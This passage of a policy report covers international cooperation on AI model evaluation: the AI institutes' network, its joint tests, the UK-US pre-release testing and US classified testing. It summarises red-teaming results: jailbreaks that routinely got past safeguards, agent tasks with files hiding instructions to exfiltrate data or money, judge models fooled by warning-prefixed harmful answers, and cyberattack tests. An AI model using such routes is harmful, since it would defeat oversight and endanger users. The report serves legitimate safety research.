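The Pentagon reviewed all of AUKUS between June and December 2025, and the partnership continued. When the American and Australian defence ministers met on October 27, 2026, both referred to the "important ongoing work" on it (Newsroom America, *Hegseth and Marles Agree to Speed Up Force Posture Work*, 2026). The three countries were also holding a naval exercise with autonomous and crewed systems off southern California that month (Singsit, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, 2026).

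Critics mostly accept that the partners can run trials, but ask what the trials have achieved. In *AUKUS Turns Five*, Edel (2026) wrote that the partnership had built the "scaffolding for deterrence" and now had to prove that it could bear weight. In December 2026, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion in *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*. It credited Pillar II with important mechanisms for cooperation but said that delivery would be the real test. According to Newsroom America, the institute wants the three governments to base their decisions on military scenarios that they develop together.

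The Australian government's own list of Pillar II achievements supports the criticism. It contains only trials, tests and exercises, although ministers had planned to bring the AI into national programmes in 2024. Some of the AI may already be in service without a public announcement.

American auditors have found wider problems that could slow such projects. Congress's audit office, GAO (2026), found that the Pentagon made 303 arrangements with foreign partners, worth $64 billion, to develop or buy equipment between the 2021 and 2025 fiscal years. Both the number and value of these arrangements fell over the period, which officials blamed on staff shortages and lengthy reviews, among other things. The figures cover every partner country, so they don't show how much of the delay affected AUKUS. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), a separate audit of how the Pentagon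 approves the release of technology and secrets, reports that the department was acting to improve its processes.

### Using the same approach for AI evaluation

As it stands, the 2024 exemption would do little for most AI institutes. UK AISI would probably qualify as a recipient because it belongs to a national ministry. But the exemption covers only military items under the arms regulations, and the institute mainly tests commercial models. The exemption also cannot override a developer's terms. This limit mattered less in the Pillar II trials because scientists mostly exchanged models they had built together.

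Its design is more useful, because governments could approve a list of testing bodies in advance, agree on a short list of material that always needs review, and let those bodies share everything else freely. Working attacks on unpatched software would need review, but scoring methods and most test tools would not. The developer would still have to agree, but could consent once for all the approved bodies.

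Advance approval matters because AI testing moves quickly. Even the State Department's average of 16.6 days would use up more than half of the 30 days' early access that the White House requested. Negotiating new law would take far longer. Australia, Britain and the United States had shared intelligence and defence research for decades, but still needed an act of Congress, a formal check on two countries' export controls and a list of exceptions before their companies could exchange much of their military technology without a licence.

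Institutes can compare their methods without waiting for such a law. In the summer of 2025, Australian and American scientists brought four atomic clocks from each country to a naval laboratory in Washington and measured them against one another. AI institutes could similarly compare their cyber tests by running them on a public model.

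## The international network of AI institutes, 2024 to 2026

TTCP and AUKUS both started with a few trusted governments and made exceptions for outsiders later. The Network's founders instead wanted institutes from different alliances, and from both richer and poorer countries, to test models together from the start and publish what they learned. The Network is the main open channel for AI evaluation, and its record shows how far governments have cooperated through it.

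### From Seoul to San Francisco

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety on the basis of "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists steps they might take, including sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harmful incidents, and exchanging or jointly building tests and data sets. The leaders also wanted to promote "appropriate research security practices", so they expected from the start to withhold some information.

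Six months later, the United States hosted the Network's launch in San Francisco. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the ten members planned to work on research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They said they might run joint tests and share results from their national evaluations.

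Each of the four plans contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can withhold a result without breaking a promise. The statement contains nothing like TTCP's fixed markings or its rules on passing information to outsiders.

The United States became the network's first chair. Governments and charities also committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and faked sexual images. In the same announcement, the US Department of Commerce introduced a taskforce of American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the NSA, to test models for national security risks. The US institute thus took charge of both the open international network and the closed national taskforce in the same week.

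### Ten members from several alliances

Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States are the four Five Eyes countries among the Network's ten members. The other six members are the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. New Zealand is in the Five Eyes but not in the Network. Germany and Italy endorsed the Seoul statement but have no seats of their own. Kenya joined although it had not signed the statement. China is not a member, which TIME called notable at the launch.

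The Network and the Five Eyes have different members, so officials cannot treat the Network as a larger version of the Five Eyes. They cannot circulate a document marked for release to the five countries among the ten Network members, and a document written for the Network does not automatically go to New Zealand, which is in the Five Eyes but not the Network.

The six members outside the Five Eyes also have secrets to protect. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate lead France's institute, INESIA, according to LNE (2025), the French measurement laboratory. INESIA's four members include LNE itself and ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. A French official who learned that a model could break into government networks would probably be as reluctant to publish the details as a British one.

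### The pilot: one model, three different scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but this mattered little because the institutes mainly wanted to find out whether three teams could test the same model and get the same results.

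The institutes' results differed at first. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore measured the model's accuracy at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the model's answers in different ways and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

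The gap was wider on a reading test, where the American team measured a score of 82.7 out of 100, Singapore's team 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. This time the gap came from differences in method rather than a mistake, as the American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions.

These results are a warning for any government that receives only a score from an ally. A nine-point difference between two models could come entirely from how much effort two teams put into testing them. The three institutes could explain their differences only because each could see the others' code and transcripts, which would seldom be possible with an unreleased model.

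### The second exercise: safeguards in ten languages

In the second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, the members tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore led this work with Japan. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results.

The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (using tricks to get around a model's safeguards). The prompts were in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model classified each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the results. Australia and Japan repeated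 the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems.

The reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, though within about 10 to 15%. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, the two models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in their best other language.

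The judging model was less reliable than the reviewers. It disagreed with them on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Its most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

The tests depended on local knowledge as well as language. Canadian reviewers found that one prompt intended to test respect for copyright did not work in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* had already expired. The results are limited because they come from a single run in each language and many languages had few reviewers.

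Britain led a separate set of cyber tests on Mistral Large. It used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, in English and Korean, and 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark. Britain ran each challenge and prompt ten times. Members including Australia, the United States and the European Commission then helped analyse the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) contains no scores for either benchmark.

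The French contribution is the clearest case of the Network sharing something sensitive. An institute under French defence leadership gave its own cyber test to a Five Eyes country, which ran it and discussed the results with other members. The exchange required no joint alliance or common clearance system, probably because the model being tested was one that anyone could download.

### The third exercise: agents, fraud and hacking

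In the third exercise, nine members tested agents, which are models that use software tools to complete a task in many steps. The Network published the results in July 2025 at a meeting in Vancouver. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* called the exercise the largest the members had run.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to send away private data or money. A third group was made up of ordinary requests that an agent could easily handle carelessly, for example by posting a list of messages that included a password. The tools only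 simulated their effects, so nobody could lose money or data.

The larger agent, a closed model, passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller, open-weight one passed about 23%. These figures reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent failed if it refused an innocent request or, on some ordinary tasks, if it could not operate its tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of innocent tasks. The tests were also not fully realistic, and some agents noticed. For example, one created a false identity as instructed, then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly.

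Two other models judged the agents' behaviour and disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as innocent.

The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cyber part on two open-weight models. They used Cybench and a second benchmark, Intercode, with 79 tasks, and gave the models ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results:

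- Different instructions, or the removal of a single tool, had no significant effect.
- More randomness in the output reduced one model's success rate but not the other's.
- Doubling the amount of text a model could process in one attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), hardly helped.
- The choice of benchmark mattered most, because Cybench was much harder.

Each task had to be run more than once. On Intercode, one model solved 57% of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and the same was true of the other model on 49% of the tasks. A government that ran each task once could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about what a model can do. Running ten attempts instead of five added little. UK AISI also reported that the models ran into faults in their virtual computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

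The United States did not take part in this exercise, although the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed it among those present at the Vancouver meeting. The testers still used an American version of Cybench. They did not have to negotiate an agreement to do so because CAISI had posted it online.

### Which members ran the models

A member can contribute to a joint test without being able to repeat it. The table uses the count in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which examined what each institute did in the three exercises. The table may miss some early work by others because the pilot's report names only the pilot's three leaders.

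| Member | In the Five Eyes | Exercises it helped to lead | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| Japan | No | 1 | 1 |
| United States | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| France | No | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | No | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | No | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | No | 0 | 0 |

Singapore did as much of the work as Britain, while Canada has no recorded runs, so the division of work does not follow Five Eyes membership. Wealth does not fully explain it either, since Canada is much richer than Kenya.

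For the third exercise, Kenya's researchers wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring guides. Kenya's was one of only two sets of new tasks from members without a leading role. Adan and colleagues found no public record that Kenya's institute has dedicated computing power, though they could not tell whether it had wanted to run the tests itself. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

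Following the advice with open-weight models mostly requires money and staff. It would be harder with an unreleased model, because the developer would have to accept ten testers instead of two or three.

Adan and colleagues covered every joint exercise the Network had published by October 2026 and found none after July 2025. The members had by then turned from joint tests to written guidance.

### A new name and a British coordinator

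The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which meant that it also no longer had "safety" in its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the Network's coordinator.

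In February 2026, the members published a list of principles they agreed on: evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for errors, report how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures. Most of these principles follow directly from problems in the joint tests.

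The members also listed questions they had not settled. One was what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold. The network was founded to share science, but its members still had no common answer fifteen months after its launch. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a tension between openness about methods and the risk of helping others reproduce dangerous capabilities.

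The American government described its purpose more bluntly. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) stated that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and that it wanted technical practices that reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". NIST credited CAISI with founding the Network, although ten institutes and offices had launched it together.

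American influence has so far been clearest in testing standards. NIST said the consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including a draft guide to automated tests, and the Network later built its own guidance on that draft. Such influence can serve American interests and still help other members, who gain from a sound common method whoever wrote it first. But a government that sees the group partly as a way to promote its interests is less likely to share a finding that would embarrass a leading American company, or to give away an advantage in cyber operations.

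### The best-practice document of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. The guidance is for independent testers who use existing automated tests. Each page carries the British marking OFFICIAL, though anyone can download the document from the website of Singapore's institute.

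Much of the document's advice is practical. Testers often adjust their instructions to get the best performance from a model, but doing this on the same questions they use for scoring can make the final score misleadingly high. The document recommends setting aside a few questions for early experiments, using about 70% to 80% for adjustments, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the end. It also recommends saving full logs and recording the exact model version and settings so that others can repeat the test, and checking for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online.

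The document does not cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, assessments that need expert judges, or studies of whether a model enables people to do tasks they otherwise could not. Governments worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons rely heavily on these kinds of test. The document also leaves out how to interpret results, which was one of the aims in the 2024 mission statement. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to write more guidance, particularly on agents.

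Individual institutes addressed some of the open questions in separate papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, and France's wrote about what to test first when money and time are short. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and methods, combined with "selective disclosure" of the most sensitive material. Evaluators would withhold data sets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with details of successful jailbreaks.

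This is a sensible rule for publication, but it leaves open what one institute may tell another in private. That is the harder problem for the Network, and proposals for tiered sharing are meant to solve it.

### Why the members shared methods but not unreleased models

The members have exchanged much of what the Seoul statement described, including test tasks, code, transcripts and translations. But no published joint test involved a model identified as unreleased. The tests were also unlikely to uncover a flaw in real software, because the agents worked with simulated tools and practice challenges. Secrecy, developers' terms and the Network's lack of authority could each explain these limits.

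Secrecy better explains which subjects the joint exercises covered than which models they tested. None of the exercises tested whether models would help with biological or chemical weapons, where even the test questions can be dangerous to publish. The Network also provides no agreements or clearances for sharing classified findings. Governments may still have shared such findings privately with individual members, which would leave no public trace.

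Developers' terms probably matter more for access to unreleased models. In the week of the San Francisco launch, the American and British institutes reported preliminary findings from their pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found that users could routinely get around its safeguards, TIME reported. These two members tested the model under their own arrangements with Anthropic, while the joint pilot used a model that was already public. Developers may be especially wary of the EU AI Office, another member of the Network, because it also helps enforce Europe's AI law.

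Secrecy only partly explains this. The Network also has no authority to change it. Its members never gave it the power to request a model, and its founding documents don't require anyone to share results. The members also gave the joint exercises the narrower aim of improving methods. Seah and colleagues state that test results and model capabilities were not the main focus of the third exercise.

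Keeping unreleased models within a smaller group can make weaknesses in some languages harder to find. In the second exercise, some of the weakest protection against jailbreaks was in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, and institutes in Japan, South Korea and Kenya reviewed those answers. Attackers can write in any language, so if only British and American testers see a model before its release, they will have to find speakers of these languages themselves or leave the weaknesses for someone else to discover.

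## Agreements between pairs of institutes: the UK with the US and Canada

Britain and the United States tested unreleased models together under a bilateral agreement signed seven months before the Network's launch. Two institutes can agree on terms more easily than ten. Each has to check only one other government's security rules, and a developer that shares an unreleased model has to trust only two groups of testers. The two institutes can also arrange staff exchanges directly, including vetting and pay. But every pair has to negotiate separately, and the Network's ten members could form 45 pairs.

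### The British and American memorandum of April 2024

Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed the memorandum on April 1, 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarizes its main terms. The two institutes planned to develop a shared approach to testing models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do research together and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", within the limits of national law and contracts, including developers' terms.

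UK AISI described the deal more ambitiously on its website, as an agreement to "share model access and enable expert talent transfers". The official summary contains no commitment on model access, and the institutes could hardly have promised each other that access because developers control it.

The Digital Insider's *UK and US sign pact to develop AI safety tests* reported that the partnership was modelled on cooperation between the NSA and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The comparison is limited because the institutes depend on other organisations for access to the models they study.

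### Two joint tests before release, late 2024

UK AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024 and passed its results to US AISI, which was later renamed CAISI. That autumn, both institutes tested the upgraded version. According to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), each ran its own tests during a limited period of access, and they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. They gave Anthropic their first results before it released the model on October 22, and they published the report four weeks later.

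The table draws on that report and on a shorter account, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

| Subject | American tests and main results | British tests and main results |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Five sets of public questions: worse than human experts on three, about equal on one, slightly better on one | Findings withheld |
| Hacking | 40 public challenges: solved 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model | 15 public and 32 private challenges: solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, against 29% |
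| Software and AI development | Public challenges in improving an AI model: 57% of the best human improvement on average, against 48% | Private tasks: solved 66% of software engineering tasks, against 64% |
| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks: most got around the safeguards | Public and private jailbreaks: routinely got around the safeguards |

The American institute used only public tests, so any other institute can repeat them on the released model. UK AISI relied much more on private tests, both to represent particular kinds of misuse and to keep the answers out of training data. It published short descriptions of some tasks, including one in which the model has to corrupt a network's address records so that victims connect to the wrong computer. On a few tasks, British experts gave the model hints or corrected its approach to find out how much human help it needed.

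UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models that the institutes tested together. The American biology results were probably easier to publish because the questions covered ordinary laboratory work, such as interpreting DNA sequences, and not knowledge of biological weapons. Because the two teams interpreted their findings together, American staff may well have seen British results that the public did not.

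The second model was OpenAI's o1. The institutes published their report on December 18, 2024, 13 days after the model's release. They again tested biology, hacking and software development, but not safeguards. The version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. It also had trouble using software tools, so both teams had to adapt their tests.

The two sets of hacking tests ranked the models differently. On the American set, o1 solved 45% of the challenges and the upgraded Claude solved 35%. On the easiest British tasks, Claude solved 90% and o1 solved 79%, a difference UK AISI considered within the margin of error. For the harder British tasks, o1's score appears as 46% in the summary but 36% in the detailed results, probably because someone copied Claude's figure by mistake.

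American intelligence staff were already involved. According to the o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), specialists from the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the American hacking tests and gave their opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the model might do in real operations. The scores were still published, and the challenges were already public.

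### Joint work in 2025 and 2026

UK AISI's list of posts up to October 2026 shows no joint pre-release report after the one on o1, but the two institutes kept testing American systems together. In September 2025, NIST announced in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security because of research and evaluations that CAISI had completed with UK AISI. Each company described its own improvements, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic in a separate post. This gives developers more control over what the public learns than the 2024 reports did, but it may also make them more willing to let testers in.

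On September 18, 2025, the UK and US governments signed a wider technology agreement. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) announced that it "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes. The clause about the institutes covers best practice in measurement and standards, better understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanging talent. It doesn't commit them to joint tests, but the agreement is not meant to affect earlier agreements, so the 2024 memorandum remained in place.

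The new agreement is not legally binding, and either government can leave it by giving notice. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, it takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate US-UK trade deal. A dispute about tariffs could therefore, in principle, delay an exchange of AI testers.

The institutes' next published joint evaluation was of a Chinese model. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to let anyone download it by July 27. The institutes published their findings on July 23. The NIST page *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests:

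- In the first, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
- The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

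Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the one success shows a danger mainly to small, poorly protected systems.

The institutes presented these results as joint findings, whereas in 2024 they had attributed each finding to one institute or the other. They also published within a week. A Chinese model that anyone could soon download was probably an easier subject for a joint report, because neither government risked exposing the secrets of a company it depended on. But the report probably still required help from American developers, because the institutes ran the American models with some safeguards switched off.

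Britain's defence ministry has its own arrangements with the Pentagon. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported in September on a new one for AI and autonomous systems, which covers equipment that works together rather than the testing of commercial models.

No agreement between the institutes requires a company to take part. That same month, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's pre-release testers, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

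### Britain and Canada, from 2024 to the renewal of October 2026

Canada and Britain announced their first partnership in May 2024, six months before the Canadian government created its institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence* commits the ministers to setting up secondments and sharing computing resources. UK AISI would also let the Canadian institute use part of its priority access to a British public computing facility for their joint research.

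Canada's institute later pledged $1 million to UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart for research*.

The UK and Canada renewed their partnership on October 13, 2026, while Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was visiting London. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work.

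The governments will collaborate on "interoperable" security standards, so that each can recognise practices that follow the other's standards. On common international standards, they have agreed only to identify priorities for future cooperation.

They will improve their arrangements for sharing information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They will also share lessons on making their societies and economies more resilient. This is a firm commitment, but it has no timetable or list of what each side must hand over.

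They will set up regular exchanges on the capabilities of the most advanced models, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The information clause is the most significant because it connects an AI institute's work to the allied channel by name. If UK AISI found that a model could attack power stations, it could send a sensitive report to Ottawa over systems both governments already trust. Originator control would still apply to anything from CAISI.

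The technical clause is weaker than it appears. "Coordinated" evaluations might mean testing the same model separately and comparing notes, as Britain and the United States did in 2024, or dividing up the subjects. The governments did not commit to sharing access to unreleased models. They promised measures on staff exchanges in 2024 but agreed only to explore the idea in 2026, and the published terms no longer mention shared computing. Some of the 2024 plans may have stalled, or officials may have become more careful about promising things that depend on budgets and clearances.

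### Agreements inside and outside the Five Eyes

Other pairs of governments signed similar agreements in 2026. The table compares their published terms with those of the UK's agreements with the US and Canada.

| Partners and date | Both in the Five Eyes | Information to share | Staff | Joint work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US, April 2024 | Yes | All activities, subject to law and contracts | Explore exchanges | At least one joint test of a public model |
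| Australia and Canada, early 2026 | Yes | Technologies, risks, methods, tools and evaluations | Exchange talent | Research and testing tools |
| UK and Australia, May 2026 | Yes | Capabilities, risks and testing practice | "Open the door" to exchanges | Research |
| UK and Germany, June 2026 | No | Best practice in evaluation | Exchange knowledge and expertise | Align research priorities |
| Canada and South Korea, July 2026 | No | Technologies, risks, methods, tools and evaluations | No published commitment | Explore developing testing tools |
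| UK and Canada, October 2026 | Yes | Capabilities, risks and methods, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Explore exchanges | Explore coordinated evaluations |

Canada has agreements with Australia, which is in the Five Eyes, and South Korea, which is not. The Australian Government's *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI* and Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding to advance AI* (2026) nevertheless describe the information to be exchanged in almost the same words. The clearest difference is that Canada and Australia also plan to exchange talent, while the Korean announcement includes regular consultations but no talent exchange.

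A government can sign an agreement before its institute is fully working. When Britain and Australia made their agreement on May 25, 2026, the Australian institute was still "being established", according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Germany's National Security Council decided on June 8 to create an institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026), and Britain and Germany published their joint statement about three weeks later.

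Germany also has to work within EU law. In the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, as reproduced by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, Germany's digital minister called the cooperation "open by design" and said it reflected the powers of the EU AI Office. The two governments promised close dialogue and better shared understanding, but did not promise access to models or classified findings.

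Britain has looser links with several other countries. In February 2024, UK AISI announced a research partnership with Inria, France's national institute for digital science. Britain chose to work with Japan through the Network. A statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs commits the two countries' institutes to deepening the science of evaluation within the Network, so Japan gains a closer relationship but no separate channel for test results. In November 2026, Britain agreed a statement with Norway, which belongs to neither the Five Eyes nor the Network. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers defence and computing as well as AI security.

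### Alliance membership and technical capacity

Britain and the United States, the closest partners, both belong to the Five Eyes and have strong testing teams, so their example cannot show whether the alliance or testing ability matters more. Britain's pairings with Canada and Australia offer better evidence. If Five Eyes membership were enough, these pairs might also have jointly tested unreleased models, but neither Canada nor Australia has published such a test. Canada's institute has no recorded runs even in the Network's exercises.

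Technical skill has not been enough either. Singapore ran models in all three of the Network's exercises, none of them identified as unreleased. Britain and the United States stand apart because both also had working relationships with Anthropic and OpenAI before the joint tests of 2024. Those relationships partly reflect skill, because a developer has more reason to lend a model to testers who can find its flaws. Skill also attracts other governments. After UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

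The public evidence suggests that technical capacity and access to developers together predict joint testing better than alliance membership does. Alliance membership matters more for how governments share sensitive findings, since only the British-Canadian terms refer to Five Eyes channels. This evidence probably understates the alliance's importance, because governments do not announce what they exchange in secret.

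Australia may soon provide a clearer case. Anthropic signed an agreement with the Australian government in 2026 that covers joint safety evaluations and information on models' capabilities, according to Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation*. If Anthropic gives the Australian institute models before release and lets it talk to UK AISI, the two institutes could compare results without Britain passing on the company's secrets.

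## How the United States moved model testing into classified settings

How much Britain or Canada can learn from an American test depends on what American officials are free to share. When the US AI Safety Institute tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, NSA specialists commented on the transcripts, and the institute still published the model's scores. Eighteen months later, President Trump told the NSA, the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities.

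### The TRAINS Taskforce

In a national security memorandum, the Biden administration told the US institute to work with other agencies on classified tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to NIST. On November 20, 2024, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members. The Department of Defense took part through its digital and AI office and the NSA, the Department of Energy through ten national laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, also joined. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than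 ten agencies.

The members contribute expertise, equipment and staff time. They develop tests together, assess risks and attack models to find their weaknesses. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten, sent a research psychologist and the head of its generative AI investment (PNNL, 2024).

A computer scientist at NIST can ask a model for help with a weapon but may need a weapons scientist to judge whether the answer would work. That judgment can add secret information to the test results. Suppose a model suggests five ways to solve a problem in nuclear weapons design, all pieced together from public sources. If a government scientist marks the third one as correct, the mark reveals something that the model's answer did not. The mark would probably count as Restricted Data, which is harder to share than other secrets, even with a close ally.

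Cyber tests raise a similar problem. An NSA specialist who rates an attack as realistic draws on knowledge of how well American networks are defended and perhaps of how the agency breaks into foreign ones. A detailed rating could expose some of that knowledge.

Each agency that adds secret material to a test can also gain a say over who sees the result. CAISI could once have sent UK AISI a report with only the developer's consent, but if the report includes classified comments from the NSA, CAISI may need the NSA's consent too. In slides from March, NIST (2026) said one goal of the taskforce was to distribute findings to the American national security community. The slides list UK AISI separately, as a partner with which CAISI has a memorandum of understanding.

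### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. The agreements cover evaluations before and after a model's release, along with other research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan.

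Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". The wording of the official announcement is weaker, because an agreement can allow classified testing without requiring it every time. The announcement also doesn't specify how a model would reach a secure network. Testers cannot send classified questions to a company's ordinary servers, so the company would have to supply either a copy of the model or an approved connection to it.

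Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed, which helps testers measure what the models can do. A model's refusal to write an attack does not show whether it could have written one, and a criminal who later gets around the safeguards will have access to its full abilities. But a model without safeguards is more dangerous to store, and its transcripts are more likely to contain material that nobody wants to publish.

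CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. It seems to have published reports on only a small share of them, partly because of the terms on which it gets access to models. NIST described CAISI's memoranda as allowing results to be shared confidentially, so that developers can improve their safeguards and testers can improve their methods.

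Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, welcomed the arrangement. He told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right home for this work and that a strong role for it could help cooperation with other countries. But that same month, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models.

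### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

On June 2, President Trump largely settled that cyber testing of AI models would be classified. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* puts the Treasury secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA's director) in charge. They had 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified cyber test and a voluntary framework for early access to models.

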